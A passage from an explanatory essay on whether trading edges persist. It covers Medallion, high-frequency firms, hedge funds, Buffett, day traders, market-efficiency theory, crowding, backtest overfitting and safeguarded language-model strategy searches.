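The 66% often reported as Medallion's compound return is the simple average of its yearly returns. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, argue that even 63% is far too high for the compound return. At that rate, the $20 million that Medallion held in 1988 would have grown to $78 trillion by the end of 2018, but the fund's total trading profit was about $104 billion. Medallion paid out most of its profits, so they did not compound inside the fund. Guo and Liu add all later profits to the starting capital, divide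 the sum by the starting capital, and annualize the result to get 31.8% a year before fees.

Their correction matters to anyone who imagines turning $100 into $400 million, but it understates the managers' skill. The calculation treats the money that Medallion paid out as if it earned nothing afterwards. By this method, a fund that earned 50% on $100 every year for ten years and paid out every gain would have a return of only 19.6%. Guo and Liu also write that Medallion's return fell as the fund grew, but that is mostly a product of their method. The yearly figures in their paper, which come from Gregory Zuckerman's biography of Simons, show no steady decline:

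| Period | Fund size at start of year | Average return before fees | Average profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2001 | $20 million to $3.8 billion | 53% | $0.5 billion |
| 2002–2009 | $5.1 to $5.2 billion | 81% | $4.2 billion |
| 2010–2018 | $9.5 to $10 billion | 72% | $7.1 billion |

The middle period includes 2007 and 2008, when the fund earned 137% and 152%. Without those two years its average was 60%.

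The record since 2018 is less complete. One of Medallion's investors told Institutional Investor (2021) that the fund gained 76% in 2020. According to Hedgeweek, Zuckerman put its 2024 return at 30% on about $12 billion, which would be below average for the fund if the figure is after fees.

Outsiders have to take most of these numbers on trust. In *Renaissance and Citadel Tell the SEC Their Employee Funds Are Zero Percent Independently Valued*, Bawa (2026) reports that no independent party values any of Medallion's assets, while independent parties value 99% of the assets in Renaissance's funds for outside investors. Still, it is hard to overstate profits for 30 years while paying them out in cash. Forbes's estimate of Simons's fortune, $23.5 billion in 2020, is also consistent with Medallion having made about $100 billion.

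### The limit on size, and the funds for outsiders

Simons removed Medallion's last outside investors in 2005, after finding that the fund's returns would suffer if it grew too large, according to The Wealth Advisor (2021). Renaissance has since kept the fund small by paying out profits. From 2010 to 2018, Medallion made between $5.7 billion and $8.9 billion a year on about $10 billion. If that was close to the most its strategies could earn, a $100 billion Medallion would have returned 6% to 9% a year before fees.

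In the same year, Renaissance opened the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) to outsiders, and it later added a second fund, Institutional Diversified Alpha (RIDA). Both have the same senior management and software as Medallion, but a very different record. In 2020, when Medallion gained 76%, RIEF lost 19% and RIDA lost 32%, according to investor letters that BNN Bloomberg (2021) describes. In October 2025 they lost 14.4% and 15.6%. RIEF then gained 12.65% in November, according to Taub's (2025) *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*. By the end of October 2026, RIEF and RIDA were up 12.3% and 22.4% for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

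From its launch to late 2020, RIEF returned 8.05% a year, compared with 9.6% for the S&P 500, but it aims for a beta of 0.4 or less. If the risk-free rate averaged 1.2%, a portfolio with a beta of 0.4 would have earned 1.2 + 0.4 × 8.4 = 4.6% a year, leaving RIEF an alpha of about 3.5%. This may be skill, but the estimate ignores factors other than the market, and if RIEF's tracking error was 12%, the alpha's t-statistic after 15 years would be only about 1.1.

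The main difference between the funds is how long they hold their positions. The Medallion investor said that RIEF holds stocks for six months to a year, while Medallion trades much faster and uses more leverage (borrowed money). A simple model shows why fast trading matters. Suppose a trader wins 51% of equal-sized bets and loses the rest. The average gain is 2% of the stake and the standard deviation is about 100%, so with N independent bets a year the information ratio is 0.02 × √N. With 100 bets a year, the ratio is 0.2, and the trader would need 100 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. With 10,000 bets a year, the ratio is 2, and one year is enough.

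A fast strategy is therefore nearly certain to profit from the same tiny edge that would be undetectable in a slow one. In the model, the bets are independent and trading costs don't use up the 2%. Few traders can keep costs that low, because they pay them on each of the 10,000 bets.

### Firms that earn money from speed

Market makers offer to buy and sell at all times and earn the gap between the two prices. High-frequency traders, many of whom are market makers, trade with very fast computers and hold positions for seconds or less.

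*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence on how long high-frequency traders' profits last. Sweden's financial regulator gave the researchers data on every trade in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014, including the traders' identities. They identified 16 high-frequency firms and measured how quickly each could react to a market event. A few firms earned a disproportionate share of the revenue, and this concentration did not decline over the five years, although new firms entered and the whole industry became faster. The entrants were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

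A firm's speed mattered only relative to its rivals' speed. To test whether speed caused the higher revenue, Baron and colleagues studied two occasions when the Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections. Firms that became faster than their rivals as a result gained revenue relative to those that fell behind. The fastest firms earned more because they got to more of the profitable trades first, not because they made more per krona traded.

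The data don't include the firms' costs, so revenue could overstate how well the fastest did. Baron and colleagues found no sign in the regulatory filings of five large firms that higher revenue went with higher spending on technology. Five firms is a small sample, but an earlier study by Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko also found strong performance. It put the median Sharpe ratio of high-frequency firms in an American futures market at 4.5 in August 2010. At that ratio, a firm would need only about ten weeks to reach a t-statistic of 2. CAIA, an association of investment professionals, describes the firms' performance as "strongly persistent over both days and months".

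The largest firms of this kind now earn more from trading than most banks do. Jane Street had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion in 2024 and passed that total in the first nine months of 2025. Citadel Securities had about $9.7 billion in 2024, and the British firm XTX Markets reported a profit of about £1.3 billion that year. These figures don't measure alpha. Revenue is counted before salaries and technology costs, and it rises when markets are busy.

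Much of this income is what customers pay to trade immediately. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $100.00 and sell it at $100.02, expecting to earn one cent from each trade. If one customer in ten has seen news that will move the price by five cents, the market maker loses four cents on that trade and earns nine cents on the others, for a profit of five cents per ten shares. A slower firm that fails to change its prices in time might trade with two such customers in ten. It would then earn eight cents on the other trades and lose eight cents on those two, making no profit.

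A stock picker has to know something that the market price does not reflect, and the profit disappears once other investors learn the same thing. A market maker can keep making money even when its customers understand how it does so, because they are paying to trade immediately. Competition can reduce what they pay, but someone must still provide the service, and the fastest firm does it at the lowest cost.

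The distinction isn't sharp. Baron and colleagues found that the fastest firms also profited by trading on short-lived information, such as a move in index futures that stock prices did not yet reflect. XTX uses machine learning to forecast prices. But forecasting a price a few seconds ahead, with thousands of chances a day to use a small edge, is a different task from forecasting which stocks will do well next year.

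### Hedge funds

Hedge funds are private funds that can sell short, borrow heavily and charge a share of profits, so they may attract the best managers. Academic tests find more persistent performance among them than among mutual funds. *Do Hedge Funds Deliver Alpha?* (Kosowski, Naik and Teo, 2007) used a bootstrap and concluded that luck could not explain the best funds' results, and that performance persisted from one year to the next. *Do Hot Hands Exist Among Hedge Fund Managers?* (Jagannathan, Malakhov and Novikov, 2010) compared successive three-year periods and found significant persistence among the best funds but little among the worst.

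Data on hedge funds are much weaker than data on mutual funds, because hedge funds choose whether to report to the commercial databases. For example, a firm might start two funds and find after two years that one has returned 15% a year and the other −5%. If it reports only the first and the database adds that fund's past returns, the database shows 15% even though the firm's average was 5%, an error known as backfill bias. Failing funds also tend to stop reporting before their last losses. Some errors instead make returns look too low, because a very successful fund that wants no new investors has no reason to report.

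Hedge fund returns can also look more persistent than they are. Some funds own assets that seldom trade, and the stated values of those assets lag behind the market, so one real gain can appear as several good months in a row. Both papers tried to correct for these problems, and Jagannathan and colleagues also estimated how funds performed after leaving the database. Their findings are therefore better evidence than a simple ranking, but most of the data come from before the 2008 financial crisis. Bollen, Joenväärä and Kauppila (2021), in *Hedge Fund Performance: End of an Era?*, found that hedge funds' average performance declined after the crisis.

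Bridgewater's Pure Alpha II shows that a good strategy can do poorly for more than a decade. The fund returned 34% in 2025, but Fortune (2026) reports that it had earned less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024, which makes its return over all 14 years less than 5% a year. Hedge funds gained about 12.6% in 2025, their best year since 2009, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Turn Chaos Into Cash for Best Gains in 16 Years* (2026). The S&P 500 returned 17.9% that year, although most hedge funds have a beta well below 1.

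Market-neutral funds aim for a beta of zero, so their returns should be close to pure alpha. In October 2026 the S&P 500 fell 0.87%, while an index of these funds from the research firm PivotalPath fell 2.48%, its worst October on record. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October* explains that many funds held the same AI-related positions and sold them at the same time, while the momentum strategy reversed. A fund can therefore have no exposure to the market and still share a large risk with its competitors. One month is weak evidence about skill, and the gap between the top and bottom market-neutral funds was 3.66 points. But years of steady returns before such a month may have been partly payment for taking this shared risk.

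### Warren Buffett

Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, has returned about 20% a year for six decades, roughly twice the S&P 500's annual return, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026). Berkshire buys whole companies and large stakes in listed ones, and often keeps them for decades.

*Buffett's Alpha* (Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen, 2018) examines the source of Berkshire's record. From 1976 to 2017 Berkshire returned 18.6% a year above the risk-free rate with a volatility of 23.5%, a Sharpe ratio of 0.79. That is excellent for such a long period but far below the ratios of high-frequency firms. Berkshire had a statistically significant alpha in the usual factor models, but not after two more factors were added. One buys low-beta stocks and sells short high-beta ones, and the other buys profitable, stable companies and sells short weak ones.

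They also estimate that Berkshire held about $1.70 of assets for every $1 of its own capital. Much of the borrowed money came from its insurance business, which collects premiums long before it pays claims, and cost Berkshire less than the US government paid on short-term debt. On this account, Buffett bought cheap, safe, high-quality stocks and used cheap borrowing to turn their modest extra return into a large one.

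This explains what Buffett did, but copying him would still have been hard. Economists identified these two factors decades after he began buying such stocks, and few investors could have borrowed as cheaply or would have kept going through Berkshire's bad years. A statistically insignificant alpha may also be large. If 18 percentage points of Berkshire's annual volatility were unrelated to the factors, a true alpha of 5% a year would have an expected t-statistic of only about 1.8 after 40 years. All three researchers worked at AQR, which sells factor-based funds, so they had an interest in showing that factors could reproduce Buffett's success.

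### Day traders

Day traders, who buy and sell within the same day, are the closest comparison for someone who runs a trading program at home. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill*, Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean (2014) studied day traders in Taiwan from 1992 to 2006. They ranked the traders by their returns each year and then measured the same traders' returns the next year. The top 500 went on to earn 0.61% a day before fees and 0.38% after them, so some individuals clearly had skill. But they estimate that less than 1% of day traders could reliably make money after fees.

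Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2020) followed everyone who began day trading Brazilian stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015 (*Day Trading for a Living?*). Of the 19,646 beginners, 1,551 continued for more than 300 trading days, and 97% of those lost money. Only 17 earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage, and eight earned more than a new bank teller. The worst traders probably quit early, which would make the 1,551 better than the average beginner.

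These traders compete with the firms described above. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko found that high-frequency firms made their profits mainly from other short-term traders, and partly from small traders. An individual also pays fees on every trade, which can turn the average trade into a loss. Making many such trades makes an overall loss more likely, just as making many trades with a small edge makes Medallion's profits more reliable. Someone who loses 2% of the stake on an average bet is almost certain to lose money over 10,000 bets.

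### What the lasting winners have in common

Most of the lasting winners trade often, at very low cost, and in limited amounts. According to The 7 Circles, Zuckerman credits Medallion's success to better data, cheap leverage and a cap on the fund's size. High-frequency firms rely on speed rather than size, and they mostly trade their own money. The successful Taiwanese day traders also traded small amounts.

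A list of winners' habits can mislead, because losers may have had the same habits. Knight Capital, one of the five firms whose filings Baron and colleagues checked, also had fast systems, but in August 2012 faulty software cost it more than $400 million in under an hour. Comparing Renaissance's own funds is a better test. Its funds for outsiders share Medallion's managers and software, but they trade slowly, and one of them, RIEF, held nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020. These funds have had ordinary results, which suggests that Medallion's short horizon and small size matter at least as much as its talent.

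Buffett is the exception on nearly every point, since Berkshire is enormous, trades little and anyone can buy its shares. It did have unusually cheap borrowing, and Buffett has warned shareholders that it is now too large to repeat its past returns.

Outsiders can rarely buy access to the other edges. If a strategy can use only $10 billion, its owners earn the most by supplying all the money themselves, as Renaissance's employees do with Medallion. If it could absorb far more, they could also earn fees by managing outsiders' money. A strategy offered to the public is therefore not necessarily worthless, but it is unlikely to resemble Medallion.

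## Why does a profitable strategy stop being profitable?

Few strategies have lasted as long as Medallion's. Some fail because they never worked, as was probably true of many published anomalies. A real edge can also disappear, because trading on it changes prices and success attracts competitors and more money than the strategy can use.

### One investor's gain is another's loss

*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) shows that investors as a group can't beat the market. It counts investors as passive if they hold every stock in proportion to its market value, and everyone else as active, including people who pick their own shares. Before costs, passive investors earn the market's return. Since the market's return is the weighted average of what the two groups earn, active investors must also earn it on average. They pay more for research and trading, so after costs they earn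 less on average than passive investors.

Suppose the stocks in a market are worth $100 billion and gain 10% in a year, or $10 billion. Passive investors own $40 billion of them and gain $4 billion. That leaves $6 billion for active investors, who own the other $60 billion and so also earn 10%. If passive investing costs 0.1% a year and active investing costs 1%, the average passive dollar earns 9.9% after costs and the average active dollar earns 9%. Some active investors can still beat the market, but if half of the active money earns 13% before costs, the other half must earn 7%.

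A strategy that beats the market therefore needs other investors to keep trailing it, and its profits shrink if they stop trading or move to index funds. Those investors can be amateurs, since Sharpe accepts that professional managers could beat the market as a group, even after costs, if individual investors trailed it by enough.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that passive investors have to trade too. Companies issue new shares, buy back old ones and join or leave indexes, so the market portfolio keeps changing. For US stocks, its turnover averaged 7.6% a year from 1926 to 2015. Passive investors may make these trades at bad prices. When the S&P 500 adds a stock, index funds all need to buy it at about the same time. Pedersen cites a finding that the stock's price rises an average of 8.8% between the announcement and the day it joins. Active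 investors who already own the stock can sell it to index funds at the higher price.

Pedersen cites an estimate that these changes cost S&P 500 investors at least 0.21% to 0.28% a year. Comparing an index fund with its index doesn't reveal this cost, because the index's return assumes the same purchases at the same high prices.

In the example above, a cost of 0.25% would move $0.1 billion from passive to active investors. This would add 0.17% to the active investors' return, much less than the 0.9 points they pay in extra costs. Pedersen, who works for the active manager AQR, accepts that the gain may be smaller than typical fees. If passive investors owned $90 billion of the market, though, the same 0.25% would add 2.25% a year to the remaining active investors' return. Sharpe's conclusion is a good approximation today, but it would fail if almost everyone indexed.

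### Research has to pay for itself

If prices always reflected all available information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would stop reflecting that information. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices must leave some reward for those who do research. They call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

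In their model, traders can pay a fixed cost to learn part of a risky asset's future return. Those who pay buy when the news is good, which pushes the price up. The others see only the price and try to infer the news from it, but they can't do so exactly because the asset's supply also varies at random. A high price may mean only that little is for sale.

As more traders buy the information, the price reveals more of it to everyone else, and more informed traders share the remaining profits. Traders stop buying it when the informed and uninformed do equally well after the cost. At that point:

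uncertainty of someone who sees only the price / uncertainty of someone who did the research = e^(2 × risk aversion × cost of research)

"Uncertainty" here is the variance of the asset's return given what the trader knows. If research were free, the ratio would be 1, and the price would reveal everything researchers know. The more research costs, the larger the advantage informed traders must keep.

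Suppose that research costs each firm $1 million a year and that the firms share $10 million a year from finding pricing mistakes. With four firms, each collects $2.5 million and makes $1.5 million after costs, so others join. With ten firms, each collects $1 million and breaks even. Firms would probably stop joining before there were ten, because each new firm's trades also correct some of the mistakes.

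This implies that a typical strategy should have a positive alpha before research costs and about zero after them. Every trader in the model pays the same cost, but a real firm that can do the research more cheaply, or act on it faster, may stay profitable for years, as some high-frequency firms have. If software made research cheaper for everyone, though, more traders would do it, and the reward would fall toward the new, lower cost.

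Grossman and Stiglitz don't say how fast a strategy stops being profitable. It can be slow, since momentum kept earning high returns for years after Jegadeesh and Titman described it.

### Good funds grow too large

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, explain how a skilled manager can leave investors with no alpha. They assume that investors add money to any fund they expect to beat its benchmark after costs. They also assume that a manager's edge weakens as the fund grows, because larger trades move prices more and the manager must spread the research more thinly. A simple version is:

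gross alpha = a − c × q

net alpha = a − c × q − f

Suppose a fund earns an alpha of a on its first dollar, loses c of alpha with each extra billion dollars, and charges a fee of f. Investors keep adding money until the net alpha is zero, which happens when the fund's size in billions of dollars, q, equals (a − f) / c.

If a is 5%, f is 1% and c is 0.5% per billion dollars, the fund grows to (5 − 1) / 0.5 = $8 billion:

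| Fund size | Gross alpha | Net alpha | Gross alpha in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4% | 3% | $80 million |
| $5 billion | 2.5% | 1.5% | $125 million |
| $8 billion | 1% | 0% | $80 million |
| $10 billion | 0% | −1% | $0 |

The manager is just as skilled with $8 billion as with $2 billion, but the annual fees have risen from $20 million to $80 million and now take all of the gross alpha.

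Investors don't know a, so they estimate it from the fund's record. If a good year raises their estimate from 5% to 6%, the fund grows to $10 billion and its expected net alpha is zero again. Good performance therefore predicts inflows but not continued outperformance. Carhart's failure to find lasting winners is thus compatible with large differences in skill between managers. Investors can still use the low base rates for net alpha to judge what to expect from a fund, but those rates are weaker evidence of how many managers have skill.

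A manager can earn more by limiting how much money they actively manage. In the example, gross alpha peaks at $125 million a year, when the manager actively manages $5 billion. If the manager puts any further money into an index, the fund can grow to $12.5 billion before net alpha reaches zero, because the 1% fee then comes to $125 million a year.

Berk and Green set their model's values to roughly match how long real funds survive and how strongly investors respond to returns. With those values, about 80% of managers could more than cover a 1.5% fee on at least the first dollar they managed. This is weak evidence that skill is common, because the estimate depends on the assumption that investors judge managers correctly. Investors would also put a lot of money into funds with good records if they overrated the managers.

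Fama and French's results suggest that investors make mistakes, since the typical fund's alpha after expenses was negative, not zero. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, also argues that Berk and Green's model incorrectly accounts for changes in a fund's size that come from its own returns.

### Measuring skill in dollars

If a manager's alpha shrinks as the fund grows, alpha is a poor measure of skill. In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2014), Berk and van Binsbergen instead multiply a fund's gross alpha by its size and call the result "value added". A 1% alpha on $10 billion adds $100 million, while a 10% alpha on $1 million adds only $100,000.

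Their example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. The fund's gross alpha was 2% a month on about $40 million in his first five years, and 0.2% a month in his last five, on assets that eventually passed $10 billion. The drop in alpha makes it look as if Lynch's skill faded, but the value he added rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and the differences between funds lasted up to ten years, much longer than most studies of alpha have found. Fee income predicted future value added better than past value added did, which suggests investors can recognise good managers.

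LeCompte reports in *Competitive Market Perspective on Fund Manager Skill* that the mean value added was $270,000 a month but the median was −$20,000, so more than half of funds destroyed value. The result also depends on the benchmark, a set of Vanguard index funds, and Berk and van Binsbergen admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. They estimate that about half of the average fund's value added came from diversification. The rest came from picking investments and timing the market, and that part persisted on its own.

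A more basic difficulty is that value added depends on size, and large funds tend to stay large, so ranking funds by value added may partly rank them by size, which marketing can increase. Berk and van Binsbergen reply that marketing alone can't create value added, because a manager without skill would have to take the fees out of investors' returns. This is right on average, but a larger fund still gets more value added from the same small alpha, whether that alpha comes from skill or from a flaw in the benchmark.

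A fund can have positive value added and still be a bad investment for its customers. A $10 billion fund with a gross alpha of 0.5% and a fee of 1% adds $50 million a year, but its investors end up $50 million behind the benchmark. In Berk and van Binsbergen's sample, the average net alpha was indistinguishable from zero. Their study is good evidence that some managers have lasting skill, but the managers collect most of the reward.

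### Large orders move prices

Trading costs explain much of why an edge shrinks as more money uses it. A small order can trade at the current price, but a large buyer has to offer more to find enough sellers. Traders often estimate this market impact with a square-root rule:

cost ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

Suppose a signal predicts that a stock will rise by 30 basis points, and the stock has a daily volatility of 2% and trades $100 million a day.

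| Order as share of daily volume | Cost | Profit after cost | Profit in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 10 bp | 20 bp | $500 |
| 1% | 20 bp | 10 bp | $1,000 |
| 2.25% | 30 bp | 0 bp | $0 |
| 4% | 40 bp | −10 bp | −$4,000 |

The trader makes the most money when the order is 1% of daily volume, where costs take two-thirds of the signal's value, and makes nothing once the order reaches 2.25%. The example counts only the cost of buying. If selling cost as much as buying, the trader would make nothing at 0.56% of volume. The rule is approximate, and real costs vary between markets.

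A signal's capacity falls quickly as it weakens. If this signal were worth 15 bp instead of 30, the best order would be 0.25% of volume and would earn $125, an eighth as much as before. Published anomalies have lost about half their return, so the dollars a trader could earn from them may have fallen by much more than half.

Market impact also explains why a backtest on a small account can be accurate and still mislead a seller's customers. The first $100,000 may earn nearly the full 30 bp per trade, but the next $100 million would not.

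### Crowded trades

Competitors who trade on the same signal use up the same capacity. Suppose ten traders each buy 0.225% of the stock's daily volume. A trader buying alone would pay about 9 bp in costs and keep 21 bp. If all ten buy at once, their combined order is 2.25% of volume, and none makes a profit.

Crowding can also cause sudden losses when funds sell the same positions at once, as market-neutral funds did in October 2026. The same thing seems to have happened in August 2007 to quantitative funds, which choose trades with computer models. Many of them held market-neutral portfolios, and they lost heavily on August 7 and 8, although the overall market moved little.

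Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, think that one or more large funds suddenly had to sell such a portfolio, perhaps because of losses on mortgage investments. The likely sequence was:

1. The first fund sold the stocks it owned and bought back those it had sold short. Prices moved against every fund with similar positions.
2. Those funds took losses, and some of them cut their own positions to limit their risk.
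3. Their trades pushed prices further in the same direction.
4. On August 10, after most of the selling had stopped, prices largely recovered. Funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

By then, according to press reports, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds had lost 5% to 30% for the month. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

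Years of competition had made the funds more vulnerable. Khandani and Lo tested a simple strategy that bought the previous day's losing stocks and shorted the winners, and found that its returns had declined as more money entered the business. Funds borrowed more to make up for this, and according to LeCompte's *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?*, the leverage needed had risen about 4.5-fold by 2007. A fund that holds $8 of positions for every $1 of its own money loses 24% when those positions lose 3%.

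Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' holdings and called their explanation tentative. The quick recovery supports it, since prices probably would not have rebounded if the funds had simply been wrong about the companies. Using transaction data, Khandani and Lo (2011) later found signs of a brief sell-off on August 1 and a longer one on August 6. They also concluded that some market makers withdrew from August 8, which would have made the remaining trades more expensive.

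The losses of summer 2025 were smaller and slower. From June to late July, quantitative stock funds lost about 4.2%, by Goldman Sachs's estimate, while US stocks rose about 8%. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) finds that stocks many funds had sold short did unusually well, while profitable companies and recent winners did badly. MSCI, which sells risk models, also found that stocks in several popular factor portfolios began to move together less, a sign that funds were leaving crowded positions. Without the funds' holdings, MSCI couldn't measure how much of the loss came from these exits.

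The funds recovered part of their losses in the last week of July. According to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025), funds that follow such strategies ended the month down about 2% but were still ahead of the S&P 500 for the year. A crowded strategy can therefore lose money for weeks without becoming permanently unprofitable.

Similar losses came in 2026. Quantitative funds' gains for the year fell from 14.4% on June 22 to 10.8% by early July, according to a Goldman Sachs note cited in Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*. Many of these losses came from crowded trades in volatile markets. In the week ending November 20, hedge funds of all kinds lost more than 3% as AI-related stocks fell, their worst week since April 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since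 April 2025 amid AI selloff* (2026).

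## Why do backtests promise more than trading delivers?

A backtest simulates how a strategy would have traded on past data. Competition and crowding can wear away a real edge, but many backtests show profits that were never available to anyone. Some of that profit is luck, because the researcher tried many strategies and kept the best. Some comes from look-ahead, where the simulation uses information nobody had at the time of the trade. AI can make both problems worse, because it can try far more strategies than a person can, and language models have been trained on text about the years on which people test them.

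### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose a researcher tests a strategy with no edge on five years of data. Its true Sharpe ratio is zero, but luck moves the measured ratio up or down, with a standard deviation of about 1 / √5 = 0.45. The chance of measuring a ratio above 1 is about 1%. But if the researcher tests 1,000 such strategies and keeps the best, its measured Sharpe ratio will be about 1.45 on average, nearly twice Buffett's 0.79. The corresponding t-statistic is 3.2, which would pass even the stricter threshold of 3 that Harvey, Liu and Zhu recommend.

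Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the best Sharpe ratio to expect from N worthless strategies that are independent of one another:

expected best ≈ [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))] / √years

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 1,000 strategies the two z values are 3.09 and 3.38, so the bracket equals about 3.26. Dividing by √5 gives 1.46, slightly above the exact average of 1.45. The formula gives these values for other searches:

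| Strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 | 1.09 |

Trying ten strategies on one year of data is enough to produce an impressive result by chance. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 strategies should expect the best one to have a Sharpe ratio of at least 1, even if none of them works. The table overstates the problem when the strategies are similar, because 1,000 slight variations on one rule count as far fewer independent tries.

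### Correcting for the search

An ordinary test checks whether a strategy's Sharpe ratio is above zero. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, replace zero with the score that the luckiest of all the tries would be expected to reach. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the strategies tried, and calculate the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios.
2. Multiply that standard deviation by the bracket in the formula above. The result is the threshold.
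3. Subtract the threshold from the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio, and divide by the standard error of that ratio.
4. Use the normal distribution to turn the answer into a number between 0 and 1. A result of 0.95 or more passes the test at the 5% level.

Suppose the chosen strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, and the ratios of all the tries have a standard deviation of 0.45, as they would if all were worthless:

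| Strategies tried | Threshold | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

The same backtest record is strong evidence if the researcher tested only one idea, but almost no evidence if it was the best of 1,000 tested. Like a p-value, the deflated Sharpe ratio is not the probability that the strategy works.

The standard error in step 3 also accounts for lopsided returns, such as many small gains and an occasional large loss. If the example strategy's monthly returns had a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10 (a normal distribution has 0 and 3), the standard error would be about 1.5 times as large.

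A different approach is to ask whether picking the best backtest helps at all. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, do this by splitting the data in many ways:

1. Record the profits and losses of every version of the strategy over the whole period.
2. Cut the period into 16 equal blocks.
3. Treat eight of the blocks as the past and the other eight as the future.
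4. Find the version that did best in the "past", and see where it ranks in the "future".
5. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks out of 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the past winner finishes in the bottom half. If picking the past winner were no better than picking at random, the share would be about 50%. In one example from Bailey and colleagues, it was 74%. Every winner had a "past" Sharpe ratio between 1 and 3, but about 78% of them lost money in the "future". The share can exceed 50% because the blocks come from one fixed record. If two versions earned the same total, the one that did better in one half must have done worse in the other. For a real investment strategy they also tested, the share was at most 4%.

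Many researchers use a simpler safeguard called a holdout, which is data they set aside for a final test. But they usually know how markets behaved in the holdout period, and that knowledge can shape the strategy's design. If the strategy fails and they try another on the same holdout, the holdout becomes part of the search for a strategy. The holdout also has to be long. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against holdouts of fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly.

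Both corrections depend on an honest record of every backtest. A seller who ran 1,000 backtests but disclosed only ten would report a deflated ratio of 0.96 instead of 0.54, and a buyer could not tell.

### What happened to 888 strategies

Quantopian was a website where anyone could write a trading program and backtest it. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016, by Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, four Quantopian employees) compared the backtests of 888 of these programs with their performance on at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest barely predicted the later one, explaining less than 2.5% of its variation (a correlation below 0.16).

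Noise accounts for some of this. Over six months, luck alone gives a Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the programs' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even backtests that measured them perfectly would have explained only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. The actual backtests explained less than a quarter of that.

Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more often an author had backtested a program, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. The theory predicts this pattern, and noise in the later data can't explain it. Measures of risk, such as volatility, predicted later results better than the Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model that used many features of the backtests explained 17% of the variation in later results, so the backtests contained some useful information.

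### When a language model does the searching

An AI agent can propose, test and revise dozens of strategies before its user sees any results. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that records every attempt and uses the count to deflate the final result. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, searched for strategies among 453 US stocks and 39 exchange-traded funds, with up to 100 candidates per search. None of their strategies passed. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the data used for the search and 0.18 on later data.

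The tests were possible to pass, since passive portfolios did. But the tests could easily have missed a modest edge. Gencay calculates that confirming such an edge in a strategy that trades infrequently takes decades of new data or a large number of separate bets.

Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, describes a similar system with more elaborate safeguards. A language model proposes trades, and ordinary code decides whether they are any good:

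- The model fills in a form and writes no code. It picks an entry time, some conditions on earlier prices and one of two types of options trade.
- The system divides the data by date into discovery, validation and holdout periods. A candidate gets one attempt at the holdout, and a crash during that attempt still uses it up.
- The costs, rules and pass marks are final before the first test. Changing any of them starts a new campaign.
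- The system refuses near-copies of earlier ideas, so a budget of 50 trials buys 50 distinct ideas.
- A candidate must pass every check, and a high average score can't make up for a failure. It has to make money after costs, make money after higher costs and trade often enough for the result to mean something.
- No more than three candidates reach validation, and the statistical test there gets stricter as their number rises.
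- A log records every proposal, refusal and result. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can delete a failure without leaving a trace.

Some of the campaigns used an earlier version of the system, in which the model wrote code.

One campaign dealt with options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, on the day they expire. The seller of such a trade receives a payment up front and keeps all of it unless the fund falls too far that day, in which case the seller takes a larger but limited loss. In its thirteenth run, the language model proposed making this trade only on Mondays and Tuesdays, and only when the payment was more than 10% of the most the seller might have to pay out. The rule passed every check in the discovery and validation periods:

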